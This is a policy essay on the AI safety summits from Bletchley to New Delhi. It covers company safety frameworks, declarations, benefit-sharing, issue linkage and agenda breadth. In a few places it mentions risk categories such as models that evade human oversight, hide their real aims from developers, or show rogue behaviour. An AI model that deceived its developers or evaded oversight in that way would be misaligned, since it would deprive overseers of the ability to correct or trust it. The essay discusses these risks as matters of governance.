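The Paris statement contains no thresholds and no mention of the plan. Officials may have continued the work elsewhere, and nine months was a short time to agree on something experts still dispute. But the governments had chosen the date themselves, and their joint statement included no account of their progress.

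The companies' promise was more detailed. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), developers agreed to identify and manage the risks of their frontier models, hold themselves accountable for doing so, and be open about their methods with outsiders, including governments.

Under the first outcome, which contains the substantive commitments, a firm assesses the risks of a model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds in advance for severe risks that would be intolerable without further protection, and explains how it will keep the model below them. If the protections can't do this, the firm does not develop or release the model. Suppose a company has set its threshold at giving a novice real help with making a nerve agent. Its testers find that a new model can do this, and that users can easily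 get round the filters meant to stop it. Under the commitments, the company has to fix the filters or shelve the model, even if a rival is about to release something similar. But the company itself sets the threshold and judges whether the model has crossed it.

Each firm had until the Paris summit to publish a safety framework explaining all this. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, records in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that four more companies joined the original sixteen and that twelve of the twenty have published a policy: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

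Eight signatories had therefore not delivered what they promised. As of December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices without producing a framework for severe risks. Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones, which people don't expect to be the source of a catastrophe. At least one company, NVIDIA, published late, as METR still listed its framework as missing in March 2025, a month after the Paris summit.

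Most of the large American developers have published their frameworks, but the three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu, are all among the six that have not. So is the French company Mistral, even though the frameworks were due at a summit in Paris. DeepSeek is not a signatory. The Seoul frameworks therefore provide a good deal of information about how American developers handle severe risks, but almost none about how Chinese developers do.

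Seoul's contribution to this is harder to judge. METR notes that companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, before the first summit. Anthropic and OpenAI both had one by the end of that year and would probably have kept them without a summit. Seoul more plausibly influenced companies such as Naver, G42 and Cohere, which had no such policy before they signed but had one afterwards. The summit gave these firms a deadline and produced a list of signatories that outsiders could check.

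The quality of the frameworks varies too. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found both strengths and gaps. Many of the published policies, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, address biological weapons, cybersecurity, models that act on their own, and models that hide their real aims from their developers. Governments had these same subjects in mind at Bletchley. However, a company can revise even a good policy or fail to follow it.

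### Paris, February 2025

Participants from more than 100 countries attended the Paris summit. The English text of its closing statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) contains nothing about catastrophic risk. The words "safe" and "secure" appear twice, each time in a list with "ethical" and "trustworthy". In a paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments from Seoul, and promised to keep working on transparency and risks to the integrity of information. Both subjects are reasonable, but governments could do excellent work on information integrity without learning anything about catastrophic risks such as pandemic viruses.

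A footnote to the French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), limits the statement to civilian uses of AI and says earlier summits took the same approach. The declarations have therefore excluded military AI from the start.

The Paris statement names science as one of three guiding principles but attaches no research project to it. The signatories' priorities were wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without too much market concentration, good jobs, environmental sustainability and international coordination. They described three initiatives to pursue these priorities. Nine founding countries, including France, India, Kenya and Chile, launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The International Energy Agency would run an observatory on AI's energy use. A network of other observatories would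 study how AI affects employment. This was more than Bletchley had offered on benefits, since two of the three initiatives had somebody responsible for them.

Published counts of the signatories differ. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gives 58 countries, Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives 61, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories of all kinds. The official Canadian and French lists both include 58 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The French list dates from the last day of the summit, so the higher figures may include governments that signed afterwards.

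The United States and the United Kingdom are missing from these lists. J. D. Vance, the US vice president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government said that it would sign only what was in the national interest. According to HRD, a spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with the harder questions of national security. The two countries' reasons therefore differed, since Vance was worried about too much caution, while Britain objected partly because the statement offered too little on security.

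Four other countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration are absent: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. However, a missing name doesn't always mean the country refused.

Work on frontier safety continued in Paris, though the summit statement barely reflects it. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes a track called Trust in AI, which dealt with the scientific report, the companies' Seoul commitments and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network also held its second meeting during the summit. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China and India were not among them. The UK and the US, the two governments that refused to sign the statement, therefore belonged to a group that was discussing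 safety during the summit.

The best-known product of the Paris summit is Current AI, the foundation that grew out of the public-interest platform. Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) reported an initial endowment of $400 million and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. Current AI's launch announcement, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), names Google, Salesforce and the MacArthur Foundation among the funders and says the money would go towards open-source tools and better access to datasets.

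Current AI has slowly begun to spend this money. According to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*, it has made its first grants, worth $3.2 million, to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data inside their territory, and tools for auditing AI systems. These grants amount to less than one per cent of the money committed. Total commitments are a little over $400 million, about the same as on launch day and far below the $2.5 billion the foundation aims to reach by 2030.

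Ayah Bdeir, who runs the foundation Current AI, told reporters that scale is not always the right measure. She has a point about languages with few speakers, where a small team that the community trusts may achieve more than a large team without that trust. A new foundation also needs time to find good projects. But scale matters for Current AI's larger ambition, a free public alternative to the big companies' models, because training and running such models is expensive.

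The foundation makes grants and has also helped to develop AI products. With the Indian government's language unit, it developed Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. In Geneva it launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot. Ten organisations built the chatbot in seven weeks, each contributing a part such as a model, safety tools or computing power. Governments at these summits say they want benefits such as a device that answers a farmer's question in her own language. The device's value will depend mainly on how many people use it and whether it gives them good answers.

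The energy observatory was a smaller promise with a clearer result. Fatih Birol, director of the International Energy Agency, said at the summit that it would open on 10 April 2025, as Climate Action reported. The agency now runs it as the Energy and AI Observatory, with data on the electricity that data centres use. The agency already had staff, a budget and expertise in the subject, and it took on a single task with a date. This is a useful model for medical or scientific pledges, which could go to a research agency in the same way.

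Other Paris initiatives aimed more to bring people together than to build anything. *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025), from France's Ministry for Ecological Transition, describes a coalition that started with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, ten countries and five international organisations. Its purpose was dialogue and joint projects on AI's environmental effects. The statement's signatories also reaffirmed their support for the UN's dialogue and scientific panel on AI, which governments had already agreed to create.

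For follow-up, the signatories looked ahead to four events in 2025: a summit in Kigali, a forum on AI ethics in Thailand, China's World AI Conference and the AI for Good summit. They did not say who would report on what at any of them, so each organiser could reasonably assume that the checking would happen at one of the others.

### New Delhi, February 2026

The New Delhi Declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) has a short section for each of the summit's seven working groups. The section for the Safe and Trusted AI group is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The change from "safe" to "secure" matters because security can mean protecting an AI system from hackers without protecting anyone from the system. The section says that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects" remains important. It then recognises the value of voluntary industry-led measures, technical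 solutions, and policies that allow innovation, all of which a company or government could endorse without having done anything about catastrophic risk.

The declaration offers more on science than any of its predecessors. Its signatories wanted to remove barriers to research infrastructure and make it more widely available. They pointed to a new International Network of AI for Science Institutions, through which participating institutions would pool their research capabilities across regions. A laboratory with good data but few computers could in principle work with one that has computers but lacks good data. The text does not name the institutions, the capabilities they would share or any field of research, including medicine.

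Most of the declaration's specific items are voluntary tools and documents. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a non-binding framework for wider access to basic AI resources and for innovation that meets local needs. The Trusted AI Commons is the safety group's collection of tools, which anyone can adapt, and it comes with a guidance note. The Global AI Impact Commons is meant to help countries copy successful uses of AI from one another. The declaration also includes guiding principles on retraining workers and on energy-efficient AI, and playbooks on workforce development and infrastructure.

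The declaration's signatories "take note of" the charter, the Impact Commons and the science network, which in diplomatic usage means they acknowledge that these exist without approving or disapproving of them. They "recognize" the Trusted AI Commons, which is slightly more favorable. They do not promise to pay for any of these tools, contribute data to them or use them. The declaration also leaves out the global governance framework that the safety group had planned.

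This light wording may help explain why so many countries endorsed the declaration. When it came out, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, counted 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'* (2026) reported 89 countries and the European Union. The Indian ministry's list now has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor areas. The list includes China, Russia, Iran, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing.

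The summit also drew very large investment pledges, which were not government promises in the declaration. EnterpriseAM reports pledges of $250 billion for AI infrastructure in India and $20 billion for "deep tech" (young companies that build on advanced science and engineering). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put the investment boost at $200 billion and judged the week stronger on investment than on binding commitments.

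These pledges are business plans and should be counted separately from public commitments. Investors build data centres where they expect paying customers, and may change their plans if the customers don't appear. Some of the projects might have gone ahead without a summit. A data centre in India also doesn't automatically widen access to computing power elsewhere. A malaria researcher in Senegal, which endorsed the declaration, benefits only if she can get time on the machines at a price her laboratory can afford. The infrastructure pledges are more than six hundred times as large as the commitments to Current AI, but only Current AI has public benefit as its stated purpose.

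The investments could still do a lot of good. India's universities, hospitals and companies need computing power to use AI on a large scale, and these private investments are larger than anything the governments in the series have offered. A future host could ask the investors to reserve a specific share of the capacity for public research by a set date, so that others could check whether they had delivered this benefit.

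The declaration makes little provision for follow-up. Its signatories looked forward to turning their aspirations into "concrete actions", but set no deadline and appointed nobody to report on progress. The text describes two of the promised tools, the Trusted AI Commons and a platform for sharing experience of AI in social programmes, as still in development. Anyone checking on the commons would first have to decide whether to measure its success by the number of tools in it, the number of countries that use them, or some improvement in the systems that people rely on.

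### The four summits compared

The table lists each official text's position and the main results that followed. The Seoul row combines the leaders' and ministers' documents with the companies' commitments.

| Summit | Catastrophic risk | Medicine and science | Specific commitments | Who endorsed | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Serious, even catastrophic, harm, above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Health and science among the hoped-for gains, with no tasks | In the declaration, a research network and another summit; alongside it, a scientific report and the testing of unreleased models | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand in 2024 | An interim report in 2024 and full editions in 2025 and 2026; three of four major developers late in giving access for tests |
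| Seoul, 2024 | Severe risks, including weapons and models that evade human oversight | Healthcare as one of several public services that could gain | Company safety frameworks and proposals for shared thresholds, both due by Paris | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; 16 companies, later 20 | Frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies; no thresholds in the Paris statement |
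| Paris, 2025 | None | Science as a guiding principle; no mention of medicine | Public-interest AI platform, energy observatory, network on employment | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; not the US or UK | Over $400 million committed to Current AI and $3.2 million in first grants; energy observatory running |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None; a section on security | Network of AI for science institutions; no mention of medicine | Voluntary charter, commons, principles and playbooks | 86 countries and two organisations at release; now 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | No deadlines or reporting duties in the text; private investment pledges of $200–250 billion, separate from the declaration |

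## Does offering benefits bring more countries into agreements on risk?

Most governments have no frontier AI company to regulate. Suppose an official from Zambia attends a meeting about testing unreleased models. She may well agree that somebody should test them, but her country has none to offer, and her health minister wanted to hear about software for reading X-rays. Supporters of a single broad forum expect governments like hers to join for the medical software and computing power, and hope they will then accept some duties on risk.

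### Why these governments matter

People in countries without frontier AI developers have as much to lose from a catastrophe as anyone else. The harm from an engineered virus or an attack on the banking system would spread beyond the countries that build AI. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a China-based organisation with Chinese and foreign contributors, argues that a gap in one country's rules could put everyone in danger. It calls this the "barrel effect", because a barrel can only hold water up to the height of its shortest stave.

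These governments can also lend legitimacy to an agreement or withhold it. Every member has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so countries without frontier developers could easily outvote the others on a resolution endorsing or condemning a set of safety rules. They could also decline to apply the rules at home. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) discusses a hypothetical organisation to govern trade in cloned human organs. The practical reason it gives for admitting countries without advanced medical industries is that outsiders might evade or undermine the rules. With AI, a government that had no part in writing the rules might invite a developer to move there to escape them.

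Some people who work on AI safety think the field has neglected these countries. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Transformer that AI safety had historically done a poor job of bringing the global south into the conversation. Rachel Adams agreed, and said that the mainstream debate had also overlooked the realities of these countries. Both wanted the global south to have a larger role in the safety work itself, and neither was asking for benefits in return for attendance. A forum devoted only to risk could offer that role too, for instance by paying for researchers from Nairobi or Dhaka to help test models.

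According to the World Internet Conference, governments of developing countries usually give priority to access, capacity building and local uses of AI, while technologically advanced countries concentrate on breakthroughs, competitive advantage and security. This fits the priorities that governments stated before the UN Dialogue and the Indian government's goals for New Delhi. But India can attract enormous investments in data centres, so it is a poor guide to what Malawi needs.

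Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, attended all four summits and defends the wider agenda. In the podcast *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (2026), he says the New Delhi summit brought in the concerns of countries still acquiring the technology. The accompanying notes mention conversations there about crop yields, public services and jobs, and report his view that these are a necessary part of a safety agenda that the rest of the world can join. He also thinks people still take loss of control too lightly.

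### How issue linkage works

Economists and political scientists call this kind of bargaining issue linkage, and they studied it long before anyone proposed an AI treaty. Negotiators combine two subjects into one package so that a party that loses on one can gain on the other.

Countries can link issues to make threats as well as trades. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) thought that most well-known cases of their time came from countries trying to use power in one field to get their way in another. For example, US President Richard Nixon pressed Japan into a textile deal by linking it to the return of Okinawa, which the United States still occupied. Tollison and Willett used the economic theory of exchange to argue that linkage could also serve both sides and help countries complete more agreements that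 benefit all of them.

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, points out that negotiators can often choose which issues and parties to include, and that this choice can decide the outcome. Adding an issue may create a zone of possible agreement, a set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. It may also shrink or destroy that zone, or let the stronger side take more.

Adding parties can also make a deal possible. One of his examples is the sale of a business whose future value is uncertain. A single cautious buyer won't offer enough, but a group of equally cautious buyers might, because each carries only a small part of the risk. The Bridgetown proposal for neighbouring countries to share AI chips could work for the same reason, since no government would have to pay alone for machines that its researchers might not fully use.

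Koremenos and colleagues offer three conjectures for testing about when governments will widen the scope of an agreement. The first is that they will do so when many countries with different interests take part. For instance, rich countries that want environmental rules often add development and technology to the negotiations, because they need poorer countries that care less about the environment. The second is that governments will widen the scope when an agreement would mainly benefit some countries and burden others, so that the winners can compensate the losers through another issue. The third is that they will do so when members have strong reasons to break the agreement. For example, a US government under pressure to tax European wine may hold back if it expects Europe to retaliate against American beef.

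AI seems to fit all three descriptions, but that doesn't mean governments should link every issue. As Koremenos and colleagues explain, each extra issue takes more bargaining and gives some government another chance to hold up the whole agreement until it gets a concession. A failure on one issue can also bring down the rest. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that early writers on linkage also stressed these bargaining difficulties. It makes sense to add an issue only if the gain outweighs the added difficulty.

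### A worked example

In this invented example, country A has frontier AI developers and country B has none. They are discussing a risk agreement, under which both would track advanced chips, report dangerous incidents and investigate people who misuse AI models. They are also discussing a plan to share computing power and medical data, most of which would come from A. Each number is how much better or worse off a country would be than with no deal, in arbitrary units.

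| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk agreement alone | +3 | −1 |
| Shared computing power and medical data alone | −1 | +3 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

B loses from the risk agreement because it would have to pay for inspectors and might lose some business. A catastrophe would hurt B too, but B gets some protection from other countries' safety work whether or not it joins. A loses from the sharing plan because its own companies could have used the machines. So B would reject the risk agreement if it were offered alone, and A would reject the sharing plan. If they combine the two, each gains 2.

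This assumes that A keeps its word. Suppose B thinks the benefits will arrive with probability *p*, and that it must carry out its safety duties either way. Its expected gain is then 3*p* − 1, so B should join only if *p* exceeds one third. B expects to gain 0.5 if *p* is one half and to lose 0.4 if *p* is one fifth. By the same calculation, if A must pay for the machines either way, it needs a better than one-in-three chance that B will apply the rules.

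B has reason to be suspicious, because once it has done its part, A gains 3 by keeping the machines and only 2 by sharing them. One remedy is to make the exchange in instalments, with each side doing a third of what it promised each year for three years. B can then lose at most a third of a unit in the first year. If A cheats that year, it saves a third of a unit but gives up a gain of two thirds in each of the next two years. The remedy is weakest in the final year, when A has no later instalments to lose. B may expect A to cheat then and hold back too, so an agreement like this works better without a fixed end date.

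### When A can manage without B

A will offer B benefits only if B's participation is worth more to A than what A gives up to provide them. In the example, A gives up 1. Suppose A could make a smaller risk agreement with another frontier country and gain 2.5 from it, without offering B anything. Bringing B in would raise A's gain on safety from 2.5 to 3, but A would give up 1 for that extra 0.5, so A would do better to leave B out.

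Before the New Delhi summit, Transformer wrote that only the United States and China could develop frontier models, though a couple of other countries played important roles in the supply chain. In the same article, Velasco asked what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country far behind it in AI development. She had in mind discussions of, for example, a new model that had shown signs of rogue behaviour in a particular facility. It would be hard to discuss such a case with 90 governments and keep the details secret.

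She is probably right about rules for training and testing the most capable models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require strict oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and says the treaty would need both the US and China to be effective. Giving computing power to Ghana does not make the US trust China, and neither the US nor China needs a share of another country's benefits.

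Controlling other risks depends on many more countries. Once a developer has released a model's files, a criminal group can run the model anywhere, including in a country whose police don't know what to look for. Smugglers can move chips through almost any port. The barrel effect describes these cases well, and B's participation could easily be worth more to A than what A gives up to secure it. The case for linkage is therefore fairly strong for tracking chips, reporting incidents and investigating misuse, but weak for limits on frontier training.

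### Doubts, rival offers and opponents at home

B has little reason so far to assume that *p* is high. Current AI has paid out very little of its money, and the global fund that Guterres proposed has no named donors. A finance minister deciding whether to pay for new inspectors would notice both facts, even though neither is a broken promise.

Politics adds to the uncertainty. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that rivalry between the US and China significantly influences how the benefits of AI spread. A country that relies on American computing power could lose access after an election or an unrelated dispute, and the hold on Fable 5 has already made some US partners uneasy.

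B may also get a better offer because of the same rivalry. Suppose another supplier offers B machines worth 1 unit with no safety duties, and B can't accept both offers. A's package is now the better choice for B only if 3*p* − 1 exceeds 1, so *p* must be above two thirds. If the rival offer is worth 2, B has no reason to choose A's package even if it trusts A completely.

Free models weaken A's position in much the same way. The World Internet Conference credits open-source models such as DeepSeek with spreading AI capabilities and reducing costs. A can't reward B with a model that B can already download. Advanced chips and computing time make better rewards because they are scarce and a supplier can stop providing them.

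A also has less to bargain with if sharing is profitable. Scholefield and colleagues report a suggestion by Dennis and others that benefit sharing may appeal to frontier countries that want a larger share of the world market. Profit makes A more likely to deliver the benefits, but B will know that A wants to supply them whether or not B accepts any safety duties.

Finally, opponents at home can block the package. Suppose A's parliament has a 70 per cent chance of approving the risk agreement and, independently, a 70 per cent chance of approving the sharing plan. If the package needs both majorities, its chance of passing is only 49 per cent. Politicians who dislike AI regulation and politicians who dislike giving chips to foreigners can both vote against it. But linking the two can also bring in new supporters. A chip maker with no interest in safety rules might lobby for them if they came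 with a large foreign order.

### Proposals to exchange benefits for safety duties

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or broader benefits. In their summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe three approaches: sharing resources, access, and profits. *Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing* uses similar categories and considers whether each approach could strengthen cooperation on AI governance. International security agreements provide a precedent. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil et al., 2024) found that these agreements often offer participating states clear benefits for joining or staying.

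*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency based on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Like the IAEA, it would set safety standards and monitor compliance, but also promote research, access and benefit sharing. The paper also proposes a separate agreement under which only countries with a certified safety regime could import the most advanced AI chips.

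This would largely solve the delivery problem. The chips are physical goods that a country receives once it qualifies, and suppliers can stop later shipments if it abandons its rules. Belfield also notes that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies worldwide, which makes the condition easier to enforce. He accepts that his proposals would make much less sense if developers could train frontier models on scattered machines or with much better algorithms.

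However, many countries can buy such chips now and would lose access if they refused to join. To them, the offer would look more like Nixon's treatment of Japan than a trade that helps both sides. They might sign anyway but apply the rules badly, and the agreement would gain members but little legitimacy.

Trade in finished AI products is another possible incentive. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan by Trager and others for an international body that would certify countries that meet its standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the US and China took part, other countries would have a powerful reason to follow. Scholefield and colleagues also cite a finding by Hoffman and others that treaties have been more effective when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement mechanisms. This finding is mildly encouraging,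 but governments may comply with trade treaties because they want the trade, which doesn't show that they would comply with safety rules attached to one.

Other proposals would reward members with the results of joint research. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a treaty to create an international consortium for advanced AI. Its members would share the results once these had passed a safety check. Copying information costs very little, so sharing results with another member would add almost nothing to the total cost, while providing another country with computing time would add a lot.

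*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) suggests an international project on AI safety research. The project would publish its safety findings for everyone, but members could jointly own or cheaply license its other commercially valuable innovations. This division is sensible because hiding a safety discovery from outsiders would endanger the members too. Both proposals offer a reward that researchers haven't invented yet, so a health ministry can't plan around it and *p* is low.

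Many supporters of benefit sharing see it less as a reward than as a way to promote inclusive growth and technological self-determination, which GovAI lists among the usual motives. On that view, it would be wrong to deny a clinic a diagnostic tool because its government had failed an AI inspection. Negotiators could meet this objection by sharing medical tools and data unconditionally and attaching safety duties only to things that themselves create risk, such as large clusters of advanced chips. This seems the fairest arrangement, although A would have less to bargain with because it could no longer attach conditions to the medical data.

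### Has any AI summit made such an exchange?

Benefits are offered in exchange for safety duties only if a country that refuses the duties loses the benefits. No declaration from the four summits sets that condition. The governments that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration welcomed help for developing countries and warned of catastrophic harm, but did not make either depend on the other. The company commitments from Seoul offered countries nothing in return for action on risk. The US and UK refused to sign the Paris statement and lost no benefits as a result. Anyone can adapt the tools in New Delhi's Trusted AI Commons, even a government that has never tested a model.

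The Paris summit might have come closer to linking benefits to agreement on risk. Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, had called for three initiatives: a €500 million fund for public interest AI, a "1% AI" solidarity mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, and a World AI Organization to define binding standards. In Belfield's account, the proposals did not tie the money to the standards, but a negotiator could have combined them by offering computing power to countries that adopted the standards. The Current AI initiative resembles the proposed fund, but the Paris statement did not include the solidarity mechanism or the organisation among its initiatives.

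The summits have therefore placed the two subjects side by side. This can draw attention to risk even if it creates no obligations. Scholefield and colleagues cite advice from Pouget and Dennis that the UN's scientific panel should report on both risks and benefits to engage as many member states as possible. An official who opens the report to read about crop diseases may go on to read the chapter about cyberattacks. Her government gives up nothing by letting her read it, so nobody has to offer anything in return.

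### Attendance is not agreement

A larger meeting may include more people who disagree about risk or have not thought about it. The New Delhi declaration drew about three times as many signatories as Bletchley's, but it did not cover catastrophic risk. The extra countries may have come for the benefits, but they have not yet accepted any duties on risk in return.

Bletchley also complicates the idea that developing countries need an inducement. India, Indonesia and Nigeria all endorsed a text about catastrophic harm that promised them no money or machines. The most likely explanation is that the text required almost nothing of them. In the worked example, this would reduce B's cost from 1 to nearly zero, so B would not need compensation. Bletchley therefore can't show whether the same governments would pay for inspectors or restrict their own companies without getting something in return,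 and none of the summits has asked them to do either.

Koremenos and colleagues explain that when membership requires little of governments, joining doesn't show which ones are committed. The World Trade Organization makes new members bring important economic rules into line with its own, and the NATO military alliance sets political and military conditions for candidates. A government that accepts such requirements probably means to cooperate.

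Koremenos and colleagues also expect governments to restrict membership when members have strong incentives to cheat, and to widen it when gains and burdens are unevenly spread. An AI agreement could have both problems, so people who accept the theory can still disagree about which countries to admit, depending on which problem worries them more.

Kenya was a founding member of both the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which works on risk, and the public-interest platform launched in Paris, which works on benefits. The platform is unlikely to be the reason Kenya joined the network, because the network first met in November 2024, three months before the platform launched. India helped to found the platform but was not a founding member of the network.

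Wide attendance has other uses. Several people told Transformer that the New Delhi summit could make officials more comfortable discussing frontier risks. An unnamed expert on international governance thought the most important thing was for the summit series to survive, so that governments would have somewhere to meet after a disaster. Both are good reasons to invite many countries, but neither is evidence that those countries would accept demanding obligations.

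Switzerland could cheaply test in Geneva whether offering benefits brings in more countries. It could offer researchers time on a public supercomputer if their government names an office to receive reports of dangerous AI incidents and publishes a summary of them each year. Switzerland would grant the computing time in yearly instalments and end it if the government stopped publishing. Neither side would risk much. By the 2028 summit in the Emirates, anyone could count how many countries had joined and how many were still reporting.

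## Does a broad agenda weaken the work on catastrophic risk?

Offering benefits may bring more governments to a summit, but critics say a longer agenda leaves less room for catastrophic risk. Nicolas Miailhe is a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, which arranges international talks on AI governance. Before the New Delhi summit, he told Transformer he was "a bit worried that this broadening leads to a dilution" of what Bletchley had started. The summit had seven working groups, and he thought a good consultant would have advised the Indian hosts to push one subject, or perhaps two. Abhishek Singh, one of the organisers, called the agenda "wide and comprehensive" and bristled at the suggestion that it lacked focus.

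A broad agenda could weaken the work on risk in at least four ways. Leaders may have too little time for it, hosts may prefer to court investors, rival states may keep quiet in a large group, and negotiators may soften the text until everyone can sign. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. A longer summit would give leaders more time, for example, but would not make the United States more willing to discuss secrets in front of ninety governments.

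### Leaders' limited attention

Heads of government and company executives already receive invitations every year to the G7 and G20 summits, the World Economic Forum, a UNESCO summit on AI ethics and the AI for Good summit, and they can't attend them all. Velasco, writing before the Paris summit, expected them to skip the AI summit series unless it offered something the other meetings didn't. She also thought those who came could not engage deeply with several workstreams at one summit, so they would either skim them all or neglect some. Paris had five workstreams, and safety was only part of one.

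Suppose a minister has eight hours for meetings at a two-day summit. If she divides them equally among seven working groups, each gets a little over an hour. At a summit on a single subject, she could spend all eight hours on what her government should do if a developer reports that a model has evaded its controls.

According to Velasco, a broad agenda also makes it harder for a host to build on earlier summits, because promises on many subjects accumulate and people lose track of them. Consistent with this, the Paris statement did not mention the shared risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

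Her prediction about attendance has been less accurate. Organisers told Transformer that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic would all come to the New Delhi summit, which had the broadest agenda so far. A summit in a country with more than a billion potential customers may attract executives better than a seminar on risk would, but their attendance doesn't mean they spent much of their visit on risk.

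The Seoul summit is the best evidence that a mixed agenda can still produce serious work. The ministers had three themes, but their statement begins with safety and the need to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks" (copy from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications). The company commitments came out of the same meeting. But three themes take less time than seven, and the UK co-hosted, having just run the safety summit at Bletchley.

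Officials do most of the detailed work, and they can meet for as long as they like. Leaders' time matters most for questions officials can't settle, such as who will pay for a testing centre or how dangerous a model must be before a government steps in. A broad summit can therefore produce a decent technical paper on risk but leave the hardest decisions for another year.

Velasco wants the series to focus mainly on advanced AI, which she thinks may have distinct opportunities as well as distinct risks. Her proposal would limit the kinds of AI that leaders discuss but still let them discuss benefits. A session on whether frontier models can speed up drug discovery would fit her forum, but one on chatbots for tax offices would not.

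### Hosts that want investment

A host spends a lot of money on a summit and wants something in return. Transformer accused both France and India of treating the event as a trade show. Around the time of the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron said France wanted to invest €109 billion in AI over the coming years, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, used the summit to announce a planned €200 billion for the EU, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. The closing statement, reproduced in the Canadian Prime Minister's Office's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists "industrial recovery and development" among the goals of innovation.

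The companies that bring investment also build the models that worry people. A host that hopes for a new data centre will be reluctant to ask a company's executive why its safety framework is late. The safety frameworks promised in Seoul were due at the Paris summit, and Mistral, the most prominent French developer, was among the companies whose frameworks were missing. The hosts had a reason not to publicise this, although nobody has shown that it influenced the programme.

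Governments reply that safety and investment go together. Macron told the Paris summit that people had to trust AI, and that without trust the technology would divide the world. This is partly true, because a bank will not buy software that might leak its accounts. But customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a pandemic that would mainly hurt other people, so a host can't rely on the market to put catastrophic risk on the programme.

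Canada's behaviour in November 2026 suggests that a commercial interest in AI need not keep a government from engaging with safety. Global News reported in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that Prime Minister Mark Carney had recently announced a $1.6 billion federal investment in the AI company Cohere. Within weeks, both Canada and Cohere had signed a declaration on AI safety. It remains uncertain how strictly the government will supervise a company it has put so much money into.

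Removing benefits from the official programme would not fully solve this problem, because the host of a safety-only summit can still court investors privately. Having someone other than the host report on which companies have kept their promises would help more.

### Rival states' reluctance to discuss security

Velasco doubted that an AI superpower would discuss national security with countries far behind it. An American official who describes how a model got past its safeguards may also reveal how to attack it. She might tell a close ally, or even China if both governments feared the same accident. The relatively small groups at Bletchley and Seoul obtained concrete commitments, as Transformer noted, and hardly anyone expected the same from New Delhi.

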